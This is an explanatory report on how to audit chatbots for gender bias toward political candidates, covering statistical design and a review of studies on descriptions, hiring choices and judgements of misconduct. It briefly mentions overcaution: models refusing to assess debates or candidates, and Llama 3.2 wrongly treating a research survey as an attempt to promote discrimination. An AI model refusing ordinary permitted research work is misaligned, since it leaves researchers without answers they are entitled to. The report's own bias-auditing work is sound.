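A double standard of the same size takes four times as many, about 78,400. The level gap compares two averages, each based on half of the answers. The double standard combines four averages, each based on a quarter, so there are twice as many averages and each has twice the variance. Larger effects need far fewer answers:

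| Effect to detect | Total for a level gap | Total for a double standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 19,600 | 78,400 |
| 5 points | about 3,100 | about 12,500 |
| 10 points | about 780 | about 3,100 |

An audit with 1,000 answers can find a level gap of 10 points but will probably miss a double standard of the same size.

### Repeated answers and matched pairs

These totals assume independent answers, but 9,800 answers to one prompt all share one dossier, so they are not independent evidence about how a model treats women. Suppose the gender gap varies across dossiers with a standard deviation of 5 points, perhaps because the model responds differently to road bills and farm bills. With ten dossiers, the average gap has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of at least 5/√10, or 1.6 points, even if the auditor samples each prompt a million times. Detecting a 2-point gap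 with 80% power requires a standard error of about 0.7 points.

Treating texts from the same dossier as independent makes results look much more certain than they are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for a reading test with several questions on each passage. The standard error was 0.44 points when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 when they were grouped by passage. In an audit, the texts are grouped by dossier. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

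Using each dossier for both genders recovers some of the lost precision. Some records produce glowing summaries whatever the name, and subtracting Alan's score from Ellen's on the same record removes that variation. Miller gives a formula for paired designs like this one. With K answers for each version of a dossier, the number of dossiers is:

n = 7.84 × (ω² + σ²/K + σ²/K) / d²

Here ω is the standard deviation of the true gap across dossiers, σ² is the average variance between repeated answers to one prompt, and d is the gap to detect. In this example, ω is 5 points, K is 20 and d is 2 points. If the model almost always mentions the road bill for some dossiers and almost never for others, σ² might be 0.10. The audit would then need 245 dossiers and 9,800 answers in all, half the earlier total. If the model mentions the bill close to 50% of the time for every dossier, σ² is 0.25, the audit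 needs 539 dossiers, and pairing does not reduce the number of answers needed.

Measuring a double standard requires four versions of each dossier. With σ² at 0.10 and the same variation between dossiers, detecting one of 2 points takes 441 dossiers and about 35,000 answers. Few auditors will write 441 plausible dossiers, but about 20 would be enough to detect a double standard of 10 points. Auditors with few dossiers should look for large effects and report that they can't detect small ones.

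More repeats help until σ²/K is small compared with ω². After that, only new dossiers help. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against setting the model's randomness to zero to get steady answers with fewer runs. A model that mentions the road bill 51% of the time would then mention it every time, which changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variation between dossiers.

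The choice of judge adds an error that even adding new dossiers doesn't reduce. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small in two applications because they left out the variation from choices such as the judge and the wording of its prompt. In a test of model safety, differences between judges made up 44% of the variance in the average score. Matched pairs should reduce this problem, since a judge that is harsh on everyone is equally harsh on Ellen and Alan. Matching would not remove differences in how judges treat women, so it is worth scoring at least part of the audit with two or three judges and reporting the estimate from each.

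### Refusals

A model may decline to assess a debate or describe a candidate, and dropping those cases can create a gap between women and men or hide one. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 1,000 requests about women and 20 of 1,000 about men, and half of the remaining texts in each group are favourable, so those texts show no gap. If all the refused texts would have been unfavourable, the favourable rate across all requests would be 45% for women and 49% for men. If the refused texts about women would all have been favourable and those about men all unfavourable, women would lead by 6 percentage points. In the reverse case, they would trail by 6.

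The auditor should therefore report refusals as a separate outcome, by gender and by behaviour, and then give the main estimate with its best and worst cases. Excluding whole models also narrows the conclusion. Pauli and colleagues left GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 out of their analysis of political arguments because these models refused so often, so their results on that task apply only to the remaining models.

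### Many tests and early looks

Testing ten attributes in summaries, biographies and debate assessments makes 30 tests. If the model had no double standards, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 79%, assuming independent tests and a threshold of 0.05 for each. Holm's method keeps this chance to at most 5%. It requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/30, the next below 0.05/29, and so on until one fails. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either method to every comparison the user runs, including any the user might prefer not to report.

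Meeting the stricter threshold of 0.05/30 with 80% power takes about twice as many answers as meeting 0.05. Naming one or two main hypotheses in advance reduces the number of answers needed, and the rest of the 30 can count as exploratory.

Checking the results as they arrive and stopping at the first significant one also makes false positives more likely. This is tempting in an audit because each answer costs money and arrives within seconds. Molitor and colleagues describe tests that stay valid however often the researcher checks the results. In their simulated conjoint experiments, these tests often reduced the sample size by more than a quarter.

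### Showing that there is no difference

A small audit will give a non-significant result for almost any model, so such a result doesn't show that the model treats women and men alike. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every difference big enough to matter. The auditor sets a bound in advance, say 2 points either way, and claims equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside it. If the estimated double standard is 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.6, the interval runs from −0.7 to 1.3 and the model passes. If the standard error is 2, the interval runs from −3.0 to 3.6, and the auditor can't conclude either that the model is equivalent or that it has a double standard.

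Wang and colleagues used this test to ask whether job seekers valued certain safeguards more when a hiring system made more errors. They set the bound at 5 points. The change for a right to appeal was within that bound and also within a stricter bound of 3 points. The change for human involvement was −4.6 points, and its interval extended past the 5-point bound. Reporting several bounds, as they did, lets readers who disagree about what counts as negligible draw their own conclusions.

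A null test is useful alongside the main comparison. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* runs its method on two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. In a candidate audit, replacing Ellen with another woman's name serves the same purpose.

### How defensible choices change the conclusion

An auditor has to choose a model version, a prompt, a judge and a rule for refusals, and several options are usually reasonable. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) measured how much such choices matter when researchers use language models to imitate survey respondents.

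In the first of two studies, Cummins used the answers of 85 real people to questions about racial preferences and about whether the world is just. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.26. Cummins then had models simulate the same people in 252 ways, varying the model, its randomness or reasoning effort, the personal details in the prompt and the grouping of the questions. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. One setup with GPT-3.5 gave 0.24, very close to the real correlation. Raising its randomness setting from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 changed it to 0.00.

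The true correlation is uncertain with only 85 people, but that can't explain the spread, because every setup simulated the same 85 people. The second study used 500 respondents and a well-known published result, a correlation of 0.72 between the patterns in real and simulated answers. Of 66 alternative setups, 53 produced enough usable answers, and their correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

Cummins studied simulated respondents, but scoring texts about candidates involves many of the same choices. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examines false conclusions drawn from text that models have labelled. By Messing's account, 31% of the hypotheses tested with leading models came out wrong under some variation in model and prompt, and someone deliberately choosing the setup could reverse the direction of 68% of the significant effects. An auditor who wanted to show that a chatbot is or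 isn't sexist could probably find a scoring setup that gave that result.

One remedy is to run every reasonable combination of choices and plot all the estimates in a specification curve. If 60 of 64 combinations show a penalty for ambitious women, the result doesn't depend on the auditor's preferences. Another is to choose the setup on one part of the data and test it on the rest, which works only with enough data. In Cummins's first study, the setup that matched half of the people almost perfectly, with an error of 0.003, had an error of 0.381 on the other half. In the larger study, the setup chosen this way also performed well on the other half.

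Preregistration means publishing the plan, with a date, before collecting the data. For a candidate audit, the plan should fix:

- the main hypothesis, with its exact wording, direction and scale
- the one outcome that decides it, preferably a count
- the masking rules, the judge, its prompt and the level of agreement with human coders that it must reach
- the number of dossiers and repeats, and the rule for stopping
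- the treatment of refusals and of texts that ignore the instructions
- the grouping of answers by dossier and the correction for multiple tests
- the bound for claiming no difference
- the alternative choices that will go into the specification curve

The auditor can tune the masking rules and the judge's prompt on a pilot, as long as the final estimate excludes the pilot's dossiers.

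## What audits of generated descriptions have found

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an audit of matched candidate summaries or biographies from current chatbots. The closest evidence comes from studies of older models that generated words to go next to politicians' names, and of newer models that wrote other documents, such as résumés and summaries of care records. Most of these studies found stereotyped descriptions. Few measured a level gap on otherwise identical material, and hardly any varied what the person had done, which is necessary to test for a double standard.

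### Words that models put beside politicians' names

*Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models*, which Karolina Stańczak and colleagues posted in 2021 and published in 2023, is the most direct study of politicians. They took the names of about 250,000 politicians, roughly four men for every woman, from the public database Wikidata. They collected the words that six types of language model associated with each name in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish.

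The models, which include BERT and RoBERTa, date from 2018 to 2020 and predate chatbots. They can't hold a conversation or follow an instruction to write a biography. Most of them learned by guessing missing words in sentences, and the researchers made use of this:

1. They put a blank beside a politician's name, before or after it depending on the language.
2. The model ranked the words that could fill the blank by probability.
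3. The researchers kept only adjectives and verbs. For English they took the 20 likeliest of each, and for the other languages the 100 likeliest adjectives and 20 likeliest verbs.
4. They reduced each word to its dictionary form, so that French *beau* and *belle* counted as one word. Otherwise the grammar alone would have separated women from men.
5. They measured how strongly each word went with each gender, using pointwise mutual information (PMI) and a second statistical model that also sorted the words into positive, negative and neutral.

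The researchers deliberately left out the rest of the sentence because its wording can influence the answer. In Spanish, for example, "Obama está bueno" implies that Obama is good-looking, so a template with *está* would make comments on appearance more likely.

In English, the adjectives most strongly associated with women included "blonde", "fragile", "beautiful", "divorced" and "pregnant", while "Bolshevik" and "capitalist" were associated with men. The models used "blonde" about 5.5 times as often for women as for politicians in general (a pointwise mutual information of 1.7). Among positive words, "lovely" and "sweet" were associated with women, and "bold", "renowned" and "independent" with men. The models also used many of men's typical words for women, but seldom used women's typical words for men.

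Some of the listed words, such as "translucent" for women and "hilly" and "bottled" for men, hardly describe anyone, presumably because a word next to a name can come from almost any kind of sentence. A single entry therefore means little, but words about looks and marriage appear in the lists for women too often to be noise.

### Kinder to women in English, harsher in Spanish

Whether the models were more positive about women or men depended on the language. The table shows what percentage of the adjectives most tied to each gender were negative or positive. The figures follow from the study's regression across its multilingual models, with multilingual BERT as the reference.

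| Language | Negative, men | Negative, women | Positive, men | Positive, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40 | 30 | 18 | 25 |
| French | 33 | 39 | 32 | 31 |
| Hindi | 30 | 35 | 32 | 30 |
| Arabic | 31 | 33 | 40 | 35 |
| Spanish | 28 | 29 | 48 | 41 |
| Russian | 29 | 30 | 24 | 28 |
| Chinese | 28 | 27 | 46 | 45 |

(The published coefficient for French women's positive words looks like a misprint, so the 31 is what the other two categories leave over.)

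Descriptions of women were more favorable than those of men in English and less favorable in French, Hindi, Arabic and Spanish. In Russian, descriptions of women contained more positive and more negative words than those of men, and in Chinese there was no significant pattern. One sentence in the paper groups French with English, but its own figures contradict this.

Stańczak and colleagues suspect that the English result comes from a few strongly positive words, such as "beloved" and "marry".

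The study didn't test why the direction changes with language. One possible cause is that people write about women politicians differently in different languages, and the models learned this. The names were largely the same in all seven languages, so a different mix of politicians is unlikely to explain much. The researchers also looked separately at politicians from countries where the language is official and found no significant patterns.

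Measurement problems may also contribute to the differences between languages. To decide which words were positive, the researchers combined existing word lists and checked them on texts with known sentiment. The 2021 version of the study reports an accuracy score of 83 out of 100 for Arabic but 55 for Spanish. The comparison was also supposed to use the 100 adjectives most tied to each gender, but multilingual BERT produced only 53 different adjectives in Chinese and 85 or fewer in Hindi. The differences between languages are therefore less certain than the English results on words about looks and family.

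*Gender Representation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that gender bias in newer models also varied by language, as well as by model and kind of stereotype. The results of an English audit may therefore not hold for the answers that Spanish-speaking voters get.

### Model size

Stańczak and colleagues were surprised to find that larger models were not clearly more biased than smaller ones, since earlier research had found that they were. In one exception, the English model ALBERT, the share of negative words was about 10 percentage points higher for men in the largest size than in the base size, but only 1 point higher for women.

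This result is weak evidence about current chatbots because the models in the study had between 11 million and 570 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while even the smallest version of Llama 3, from 2024, has 8 billion. A study of newer models, *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025), found that larger models generated stories that matched stereotypes from psychology more closely. The two studies measured different things, but the second is the better guide for chatbots because it used models that can write whole texts.

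In the study of politicians' names, the models had only a name on which to base words like "fragile", so their descriptions were stereotyped. The sentiment figures don't strictly measure a level gap, because the women and men were different people with different records, and words such as "divorced" may partly reflect facts about some of them. The study also can't show a double standard, because it didn't vary the politicians' behaviour.

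### What people write about politicians

Largely the same pattern appears in human writing, from which the models may have learned these associations. In the Reddit comments that Marjanovic and colleagues analysed, 19% of the 100 words most strongly associated with women politicians concerned the body, 7% clothing and 6% family. Of the words for men, 3% concerned the body and none concerned clothing or family. Words about professions and political beliefs made up 20% of the men's list and 7% of the women's.

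The comments were about equally positive towards women and men, averaging 0.314 for women and 0.325 for men on a scale from 0 to 1.

Political communities differed more in how they named politicians. Users in all of them were more likely to call women than men by first name alone, but the odds were 8.5 times higher for women on left-leaning forums and 18.8 times higher on r/The_Donald, a far-right forum that Reddit later banned. A model's descriptions could therefore depend on which forums its developers include in the training data.

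The software that linked comments to politicians found the right woman in only half of the test cases, which weakens these figures. Marjanovic and colleagues estimate that they captured about 31% of the conversation about women on the forums they studied. If the software most often missed women whom users called by surname alone, then part of the naming gap comes from its errors.

News coverage shows a similar pattern. *Gender Differences in Political Media Coverage* (Van der Pas and Aaldering, 2020) reviewed 90 studies of more than 750,000 news stories, about two thirds of them from the United States and Canada. The review mostly counted how many studies found a difference in each direction. Most clearly, journalists wrote more about women's appearance and family and mentioned women's gender more often. They also tended to rate men's chances of winning higher and to quote men more. There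 was weaker evidence that they matched politicians with the traits and issues stereotypical of their gender.

The studies showed no clear gender gap in overall tone. Some found more positive coverage of men, about as many found more positive coverage of women, and about as many found no difference.

The gender gap in coverage depended on the electoral system. Women and men were about equally visible in countries such as the United States and Britain, where the candidate with the most votes wins the seat. In countries with proportional representation, all of them European, men were 17 points more visible. A chatbot may produce less about women candidates in those countries simply because its training data contains less about them.

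In *Political Leadership in the Media*, Aaldering and Van der Pas analysed every Dutch national newspaper from September 2006 to September 2012. They found that male politicians got more coverage of their leadership traits than female politicians, but only outside election campaigns. Training data include articles from both periods, so a model could learn this imbalance even if journalists take more care before a vote.

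The finding closest to a double standard concerns debates. Elisabeth Gidengil and Joanna Everitt studied coverage of Canadian party leaders' debates and found that journalists overemphasised women's combative behaviour and described it in more aggressive language. Journalists were also more likely to interpret what women said, rather than simply report it as they would for a man. If they describe the same interruption as more hostile when a woman makes it, they are applying a double standard. Van der Pas and Aaldering note that all of this research comes from the same two authors and the same country, so it is weak evidence for a general claim, but it is a good reason to test how models describe interruptions when they assess debates.

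Few of the news studies account for how politicians present themselves. A woman who campaigns as a mother of three will probably get more coverage of her children, even from an unbiased reporter. Self-presentation matters for judging whether journalists are biased, but it matters less for predicting what models will write, because they can learn the association whatever caused it.

### Whether models stereotype more than people

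Two studies from 2026 suggest that current language models exaggerate at least some of the stereotypes in human writing.

Alexandra Wölfle and Desiree Schmuck used ratings, stories and images to compare ChatGPT with people on two stereotypes, that women are warm and that men are competent. In a blog post about the study, *Are Bots More Biased Than Humans?*, Lee reports that gender differences were larger in ChatGPT's output than in human-made content.

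Dai, Ma and Wu (2026), in *LLMs Amplify Gendered Empathy Stereotypes and Influence Major and Career Recommendations*, compared how often models and people linked empathy with women. The researchers distinguished three parts of empathy: feeling what others feel, paying attention to others' feelings, and acting on those feelings. Overall, the models had stronger stereotypes than the people did.

Both studies concern stereotypes, not double standards. They also gave the models more freedom than a candidate summary would, because a model inventing a character has to make up a personality rather than describe a record like Ellen Marsh's, which includes a road-funding bill. The results are more relevant when a voter asks about an obscure candidate and the model has to fill gaps. Exaggerated warmth could then matter, because praise for communal traits made women seem less viable in the media experiments.

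People may also censor themselves more when they know researchers are studying them. In that case, comparing models with survey answers would overstate how much the models exaggerate. Comparing the models with ordinary writing, such as news articles or published biographies, avoids this problem.

### Letters and essays

Early audits compared how chatbots described men and women in whole documents. In 2023, Wan and colleagues had ChatGPT and Alpaca, another early chatbot model, write reference letters. The letters described men in more agentic language than women, and invented details widened the gap. In 2024, Wan and Chang extended the work to biographies and reviews of professors. They found larger gender gaps in generated texts than in human-written ones, and the least agentic language in texts about Black women. All of these models are now obsolete, so the results can't replace tests of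 current ones.

*Contaminated Collaboration*, a 2026 experiment, found a much smaller gap when the prompt was neutral. A language model wrote essays about the subjects of biographies, 400 about men and 400 about women for each kind of prompt. With the neutral prompt, 61.0% of the sentences about men were agentic, compared with 59.1% of those about women. This 1.9-point difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 4.2 points (treating the essays as independent).

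When a prompt pushed the model towards gender bias, the share of agentic language rose slightly to 63.1% for men and fell to 28.8% for women. The drop for women accounted for almost all of the gap.

With neutral instructions, the gender gap in the level of agentic language was small at most. The biased result shows how easily instructions can create such a gap. An audit of candidate descriptions that used only a neutral system prompt would miss this risk, which could come from a campaign's own chatbot or a voter's slanted question. Neither result shows a double standard, because the researchers varied the model's instructions and not the behaviour of the people in the essays.

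### Résumés that make women younger

More recent evidence that models invent different facts for women and men comes from résumés. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues first looked at the ages of people in almost 1.4 million online images and videos. Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online* reports that women looked younger than men in the same job, especially in high-status jobs such as medicine and banking. US census data show no such age difference in these occupations.

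The researchers then had ChatGPT create and rate around 35,000 résumés. It made the women slightly younger and less experienced than the men, even when the résumés started from the same information, according to Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* (2025).

Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that the team also examined nine language models and found a distorted portrayal of older women in them. Guilbeault takes the stereotype's presence in text without pictures as a sign that it is part of how people categorise each other.

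The invented ages and careers are stereotyped descriptions, because nothing in the prompt supported them. They are also a level gap, because the women and men started out the same. ChatGPT also gave older men higher ratings. This result points toward a double standard in the strict sense, which would mean that age raises men's ratings more than women's.

It is less clear that the same thing would happen to candidates. A model writing a biography from a fact sheet is given dates, so it would have to contradict its source to make Laura Finch younger than Mark, though it could still shorten her career by leaving out jobs. The risk is greater when a chatbot writes about a little-known candidate from memory. Voters in Ono and Burden's experiment rewarded experience, but a slight difference in invented experience would presumably have little effect.

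### Summaries of care records

The study most like a candidate audit is Rickman's at the London School of Economics, in which models summarised gender-swapped care records much as a chatbot would summarise a candidate's dossier. Four models (Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 3, and BART and T5, both from 2019) generated 29,616 pairs of summaries from 617 matched pairs of records.

The results depended heavily on the model. Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any of Rickman's measures. BART and T5 showed some, and Gemma showed the most, although it was about five years newer than either.

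Gemma wrote more directly about men's health problems and played down women's. In one pair of summaries, it described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. When the same record was about a woman, it described her as independent and able to look after herself despite her limitations.

This is a level gap in emphasis. It is better evidence than a difference between real men and women because the records matched. It could also reflect a double standard about illness, in which the same condition changes a man's summary more than a woman's. Rickman would have needed versions of each record with and without the condition to test this.

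Llama 3 showed no gender bias in Rickman's study but had the largest overall bias of the three models Wan and Chang tested. One likely explanation is that Wan and Chang's models had to make up much of what they wrote, while Rickman's had a detailed record to follow. If so, a chatbot will stereotype a candidate less when a voter pastes in a voting record than when the voter gives only a name. Because the two studies also used different measures, an auditor would have to give one model both tasks to test this explanation.

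Gemma's tendency to play down women's problems may keep them from getting care they need, but playing down a female candidate's failures would help her. A summary of Ellen Marsh in this style might soften a failed bill or a missed vote while stating the same facts about Alan bluntly. It might also soften her achievements. Care records mostly list needs, so they can't show which would happen.

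## What audits of model choices and judgements have found

Researchers have also had models choose between people, predict how politicians vote and judge misconduct. Choices and ratings are easier to count than the tone of a paragraph, so these audits can show more clearly which gender a model favours. In the newer audits, models favour women more often than they favour men, but the size of the preference depends heavily on the model and the task. None of the audits covers the leading models of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, and some cover models two or three years old.

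### Simulated voters in candidate experiments

Hung, Midha and colleagues came closest to repeating the experiments on voters. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (September 2026), they reported running five models through six published conjoint experiments. Two of the six, one by Ono and Burden and the other by Teele, Kalla and Rosenbluth, concern candidate gender.

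The method gives every human respondent a simulated twin:

1. The researchers took a respondent's demographic details from the original data and wrote them into the prompt. In one example, from an experiment on immigration, the model plays a 35-year-old man in California with a college education, a middle income and centrist politics.
2. The model saw the same pairs of profiles as that respondent, one pair at a time, and chose one profile from each pair.
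3. The researchers calculated AMCEs from the simulated choices and compared them with the human ones.

The twins share both demographics and profiles, so a different mix of voters or candidates can't explain a difference between the two sets of results.

The prompt instructed the model to predict a particular person's choice, not give its own opinion. It also instructed the model not to refuse, because Llama 3.2 had misclassified one of the surveys as an attempt to promote discrimination. The results therefore show how well models imitate voters, and a model could imitate a sexist voter accurately and still write fair summaries.

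The models did fairly well on the direction of effects. Hung and colleagues wanted at least 70% of a model's estimates to have the same sign as the human ones, whereas random guessing would match about half. In the two gender studies, the models usually reached that threshold or came close.

The models were much worse at matching the size of effects than their direction. The typical error was often above 5 percentage points, about as large as the median effect in well-known conjoint experiments. That is also twice the 2.4-point penalty that Ono and Burden found for women running for president, so a model could pass the test for direction overall and still get the gender effect badly wrong. In Ono and Burden's experiment, the models often matched even the overall pattern of large and small effects poorly, and for some subgroups of voters their results correlated negatively with the human results.

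Hung and colleagues measured stability by dividing the spread of each estimate across models by its typical standard error. A ratio above 1 means the choice of model changes the estimate more than sampling error does. In every study, many estimates had ratios above 1. Changing a model's randomness setting mattered much less, and in Teele and colleagues' experiment it made almost no difference. A researcher who simulated voters with GPT-4o could therefore reach different conclusions from one who simulated the same voters with Llama 3.3.

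In every experiment, all five models passed a test of how often each attribute appeared among the chosen profiles. This result is weaker than it looks for gender. About half of all the profiles were women, so women would make up about half of the chosen ones even if a model chose at random. No model predicted individual respondents' choices to the standard the researchers had set.

The paper by Hung and colleagues doesn't print the gender coefficients in its text or appendix tables. It reports only the models' agreement with people across all attributes combined, so a reader can't tell whether the simulated voters penalised women running for president as the real voters did. In their most relevant comparison, they estimated how marriage and children changed support for women and for men separately, which directly tests for a double standard about family. Here too, they report only how closely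 the models matched people overall.

The five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) date from 2024 and 2025. The researchers avoided advanced reasoning models, which cost more and might reason at length about choices that people make quickly. Even the matches they found may overstate what the models can do, since the models could have been trained on the published results.

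### Guessing a speaker's gender

In *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025) tested five models from 2024 and early 2025 on real politicians' words instead of tables of attributes. Their dataset, EuroParlVote, links about 22,000 speeches in the European Parliament to the speakers' votes.

In one task, the models read a speech and guessed whether a man or a woman had given it. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, attributed 71% of women's speeches to men and 18% of men's speeches to women. GPT-4o's errors were spread much more evenly between women's and men's speeches.

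This is weaker evidence of prejudice than it seems. Men gave 59% of the test speeches, so always answering "male" would be right 59% of the time. Llama was right 60% of the time and GPT-4o 61%. Formal speeches apparently contain few usable clues to the speaker's gender, and without clues a model loses little accuracy by guessing the majority gender. Llama's errors may mostly reflect an assumption that politicians are men, which is a stereotype but also roughly consistent with the share of men in Parliament.

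*ParlAI Vote*, a follow-up project, examined 792 cases in which GPT-4o was confident but wrong about a speaker's gender, and counted the words in its explanations. The model cited "assertive" 515 times and "direct" 372 times as signs of a male speaker, and "emotional" 183 times and "empathetic" 148 times as signs of a female one. When the explanation for an error mentioned economic policy, the model had guessed "male" in 145 cases and "female" in 31. When it mentioned human rights, the model had guessed "male" in 3 cases and "female" in 65.

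Voters make the same associations between gender and agentic or communal traits. The count covers only wrong guesses, so it can't show how often the same cues led to right ones. A model's explanation also may not describe what produced its answer. Associating assertiveness with men makes a penalty for assertive women plausible, but showing that one exists would require a separate test.

### Predicting votes under different gender labels

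Yang and colleagues also had the models predict the speaker's vote from the speech, under the different gender labels described earlier. The table shows the percentage of votes each model predicted correctly.

| Model | All labelled male | All labelled female | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 77.8 | 70.6 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 67.6 | 63.3 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.4 | 78.3 | 3.1 |
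| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.3 | 81.4 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 83.7 | 83.7 | 0.1 |

Comparing two pairs of runs helps show how much of this is noise. The true-label and reversed-label runs together contain the same prompts as the all-male and all-female runs together, because each pair includes every speech once with each label. The two pairs should therefore have the same average accuracy, apart from chance. Claude's averages are 79.9% and 82.1%, a mismatch big enough to make its 3-point gender difference hard to trust. Mistral's are 74.2% and 75.2%, so its 7-point difference is more likely to be real.

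Wrong labels explain some of Mistral's difference, since calling every speaker female mislabels 59% of the speeches and calling every speaker male mislabels 41%. But they can't explain all of it, because comparing the four runs suggests that the female label lowered accuracy by between 2 and 7 points even on speeches by women.

An accuracy gap is not a double standard, because accuracy measures how often predictions match real votes, not how favourably the model rates the speaker. Mistral's published scores imply that it predicted a vote in favour about 5 percentage points more often when the speaker was labelled female. Perhaps this reflects a stereotype that women are more agreeable. But voting for a bill is no better or worse than voting against it, so the prediction doesn't rate the speaker favourably or unfavourably.

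Equal accuracy doesn't rule out unequal treatment either. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 speeches under each label, but its 20 errors are all votes in favour when the label is female and all votes against when it is male. It has no accuracy gap, yet it assumes that women go along with proposals and men resist them. (GPT-4o doesn't do this, since its scores for both kinds of vote hardly changed with the label.)

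To find a double standard, the researchers would have had to vary the speaker's conduct as well, for example by adding an attack on an opponent, and ask the model to evaluate the speaker.

### Comparing Harris, Trump and Biden

Cen and colleagues asked models to evaluate real candidates during the 2024 election. Their audit included the question "Which candidate is most [trait]?", asked with 27 descriptions such as "trustworthy" and "divisive". GPT-4o mini then scored how strongly each answer pointed to Kamala Harris, Donald Trump or Joe Biden.

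On average across models, Harris scored high on "compassionate" and "honorable", while Trump scored high on "divisive", "charismatic", "temperamental" and "corrupt". They scored about the same on "competent", "qualified", "likable", "trustworthy" and "weak".

These results can't show that gender played any part in the models linking Harris with compassion and Trump with charisma, though both fit the usual stereotypes. The two candidates also differ in party, race, career and almost everything they have said in public. Biden is a partial control because he is a man from Harris's party, and he ranked above both of them on "collaborative" and "diplomatic", which are stereotypically feminine traits. But he was also the sitting president. All the models came out before July 2024, while he was still running, so their training data probably contained much more about him as a candidate than about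 Harris.

The scores changed after Harris won the nomination on 5 August. Biden's fell on nearly every trait. His share of "compassionate" and "likable" went almost entirely to Harris, while his share of "competent", "decisive" and "qualified" went mostly to Trump, even though Harris was Biden's vice president. The pattern only partly fits a gender stereotype, because Harris also took over Biden's share of "authoritative" and "strategic", and Trump took most of his share of "trustworthy". The cause of the change is unclear. Most of the models had no internet access, so they couldn't have read about the nomination, and Cen and colleagues warn against treating the change as an effect of it.

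Refusals make the scores still harder to interpret. For every trait, more than 40% of the weight went to "other" or "unsure", and the comparison excludes those answers. They were especially common for "weak" and "incompetent", which are among the traits where a double standard would matter most.

### Choosing between equal applicants

Studies of job applications avoid the problem of comparing real people, because a researcher can put any name on a résumé. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two résumés for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked which applicant was better qualified. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so the male and female applicants had the same qualifications overall.

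The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. All 22 models favoured women by a statistically significant margin, and the margin was also significant in all 70 professions except carpenter. Adding an explicit "Gender: Female" or "Gender: Male" line raised the women's share to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and balanced which gender got which label, the preference disappeared, as expected if the names had caused it.

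The models' 56.9 to 43.1 split in hiring choices is a gap of nearly 14 points. Ono and Burden found a gap of 2.5 points, in men's favour, in contests between a man and a woman. Hiring and voting are different decisions, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that the models merely copied a preference that large from the public.

The gap nearly vanished when the models rated one résumé at a time on a scale from 1 to 10. Women still scored slightly higher on average, but the difference was negligible (0.09 standard deviations) and not significant for any single model. A likely explanation is that the paired résumés were almost equally good, so even a faint preference could decide the result when a model had to pick one. A voter who asks a chatbot to compare two similar candidates may therefore encounter a bias that wouldn't appear in separate summaries of them.

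The order of the résumés affected the models' choices even more than gender did. The models chose the résumé listed first 63.5% of the time, 27 percentage points more often than the one listed second. This doesn't distort Rozado's gender result, because the design balanced the order, but a test that always listed the woman first couldn't separate the effect of gender from the effect of order.

The models favoured women more strongly in professions where more women work (a correlation of 0.48). If the same were true of political offices, which nobody has tested, women might have a smaller advantage, or none, in contests for an office that only men have held. Rozado also kept the qualifications in each pair similar, so the experiment found an overall preference for women but can't show whether a weakness on a résumé hurts a woman's chances more than a man's.

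Models don't favour women in every kind of choice. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) had models select ten references from lists of academic articles. When the lists had equal numbers of articles by women and men, the models selected both at about the same rate. Perhaps a name has less effect in a list of 20 or more articles than in a choice between two résumés.

The models Rozado tested date mostly from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Larger models and those that reason at length before answering were no less biased, so there is no particular reason to expect the bias to disappear as models improve.

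### Judging the same misconduct

Résumés contain mostly favourable information, but Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, tested how models respond to bad behaviour, using 1,298 invented conflicts. In one, the user runs a small apiary with a partner, has spent the money meant for the bees' winter sugar on something else, and asks whether that was reasonable. The message has two nearly identical versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman".

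All ten models were harsher on men in the conflicts between couples. On average, answers fully blamed the man 23 percentage points more often than the woman, and used about three more punitive words for him. GPT-5.4 fully blamed the man 90% of the time and the woman 68%. The gap in full blame ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5 to 37 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. The models showed women more empathy and offered more possible reasons for their actions.

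Swapping the user's gender in the couples' conflicts also swaps the other person's, as in a debate between a man and a woman, so the models may be harsher on men or more protective of women who have been wronged. Si and colleagues' other conflicts take place in workplaces and public spaces and leave the other person's gender unstated, which makes them a better guide to how models might treat a politician's misconduct. The bias in these conflicts had the same direction but was much smaller, at about 6 points for full blame.

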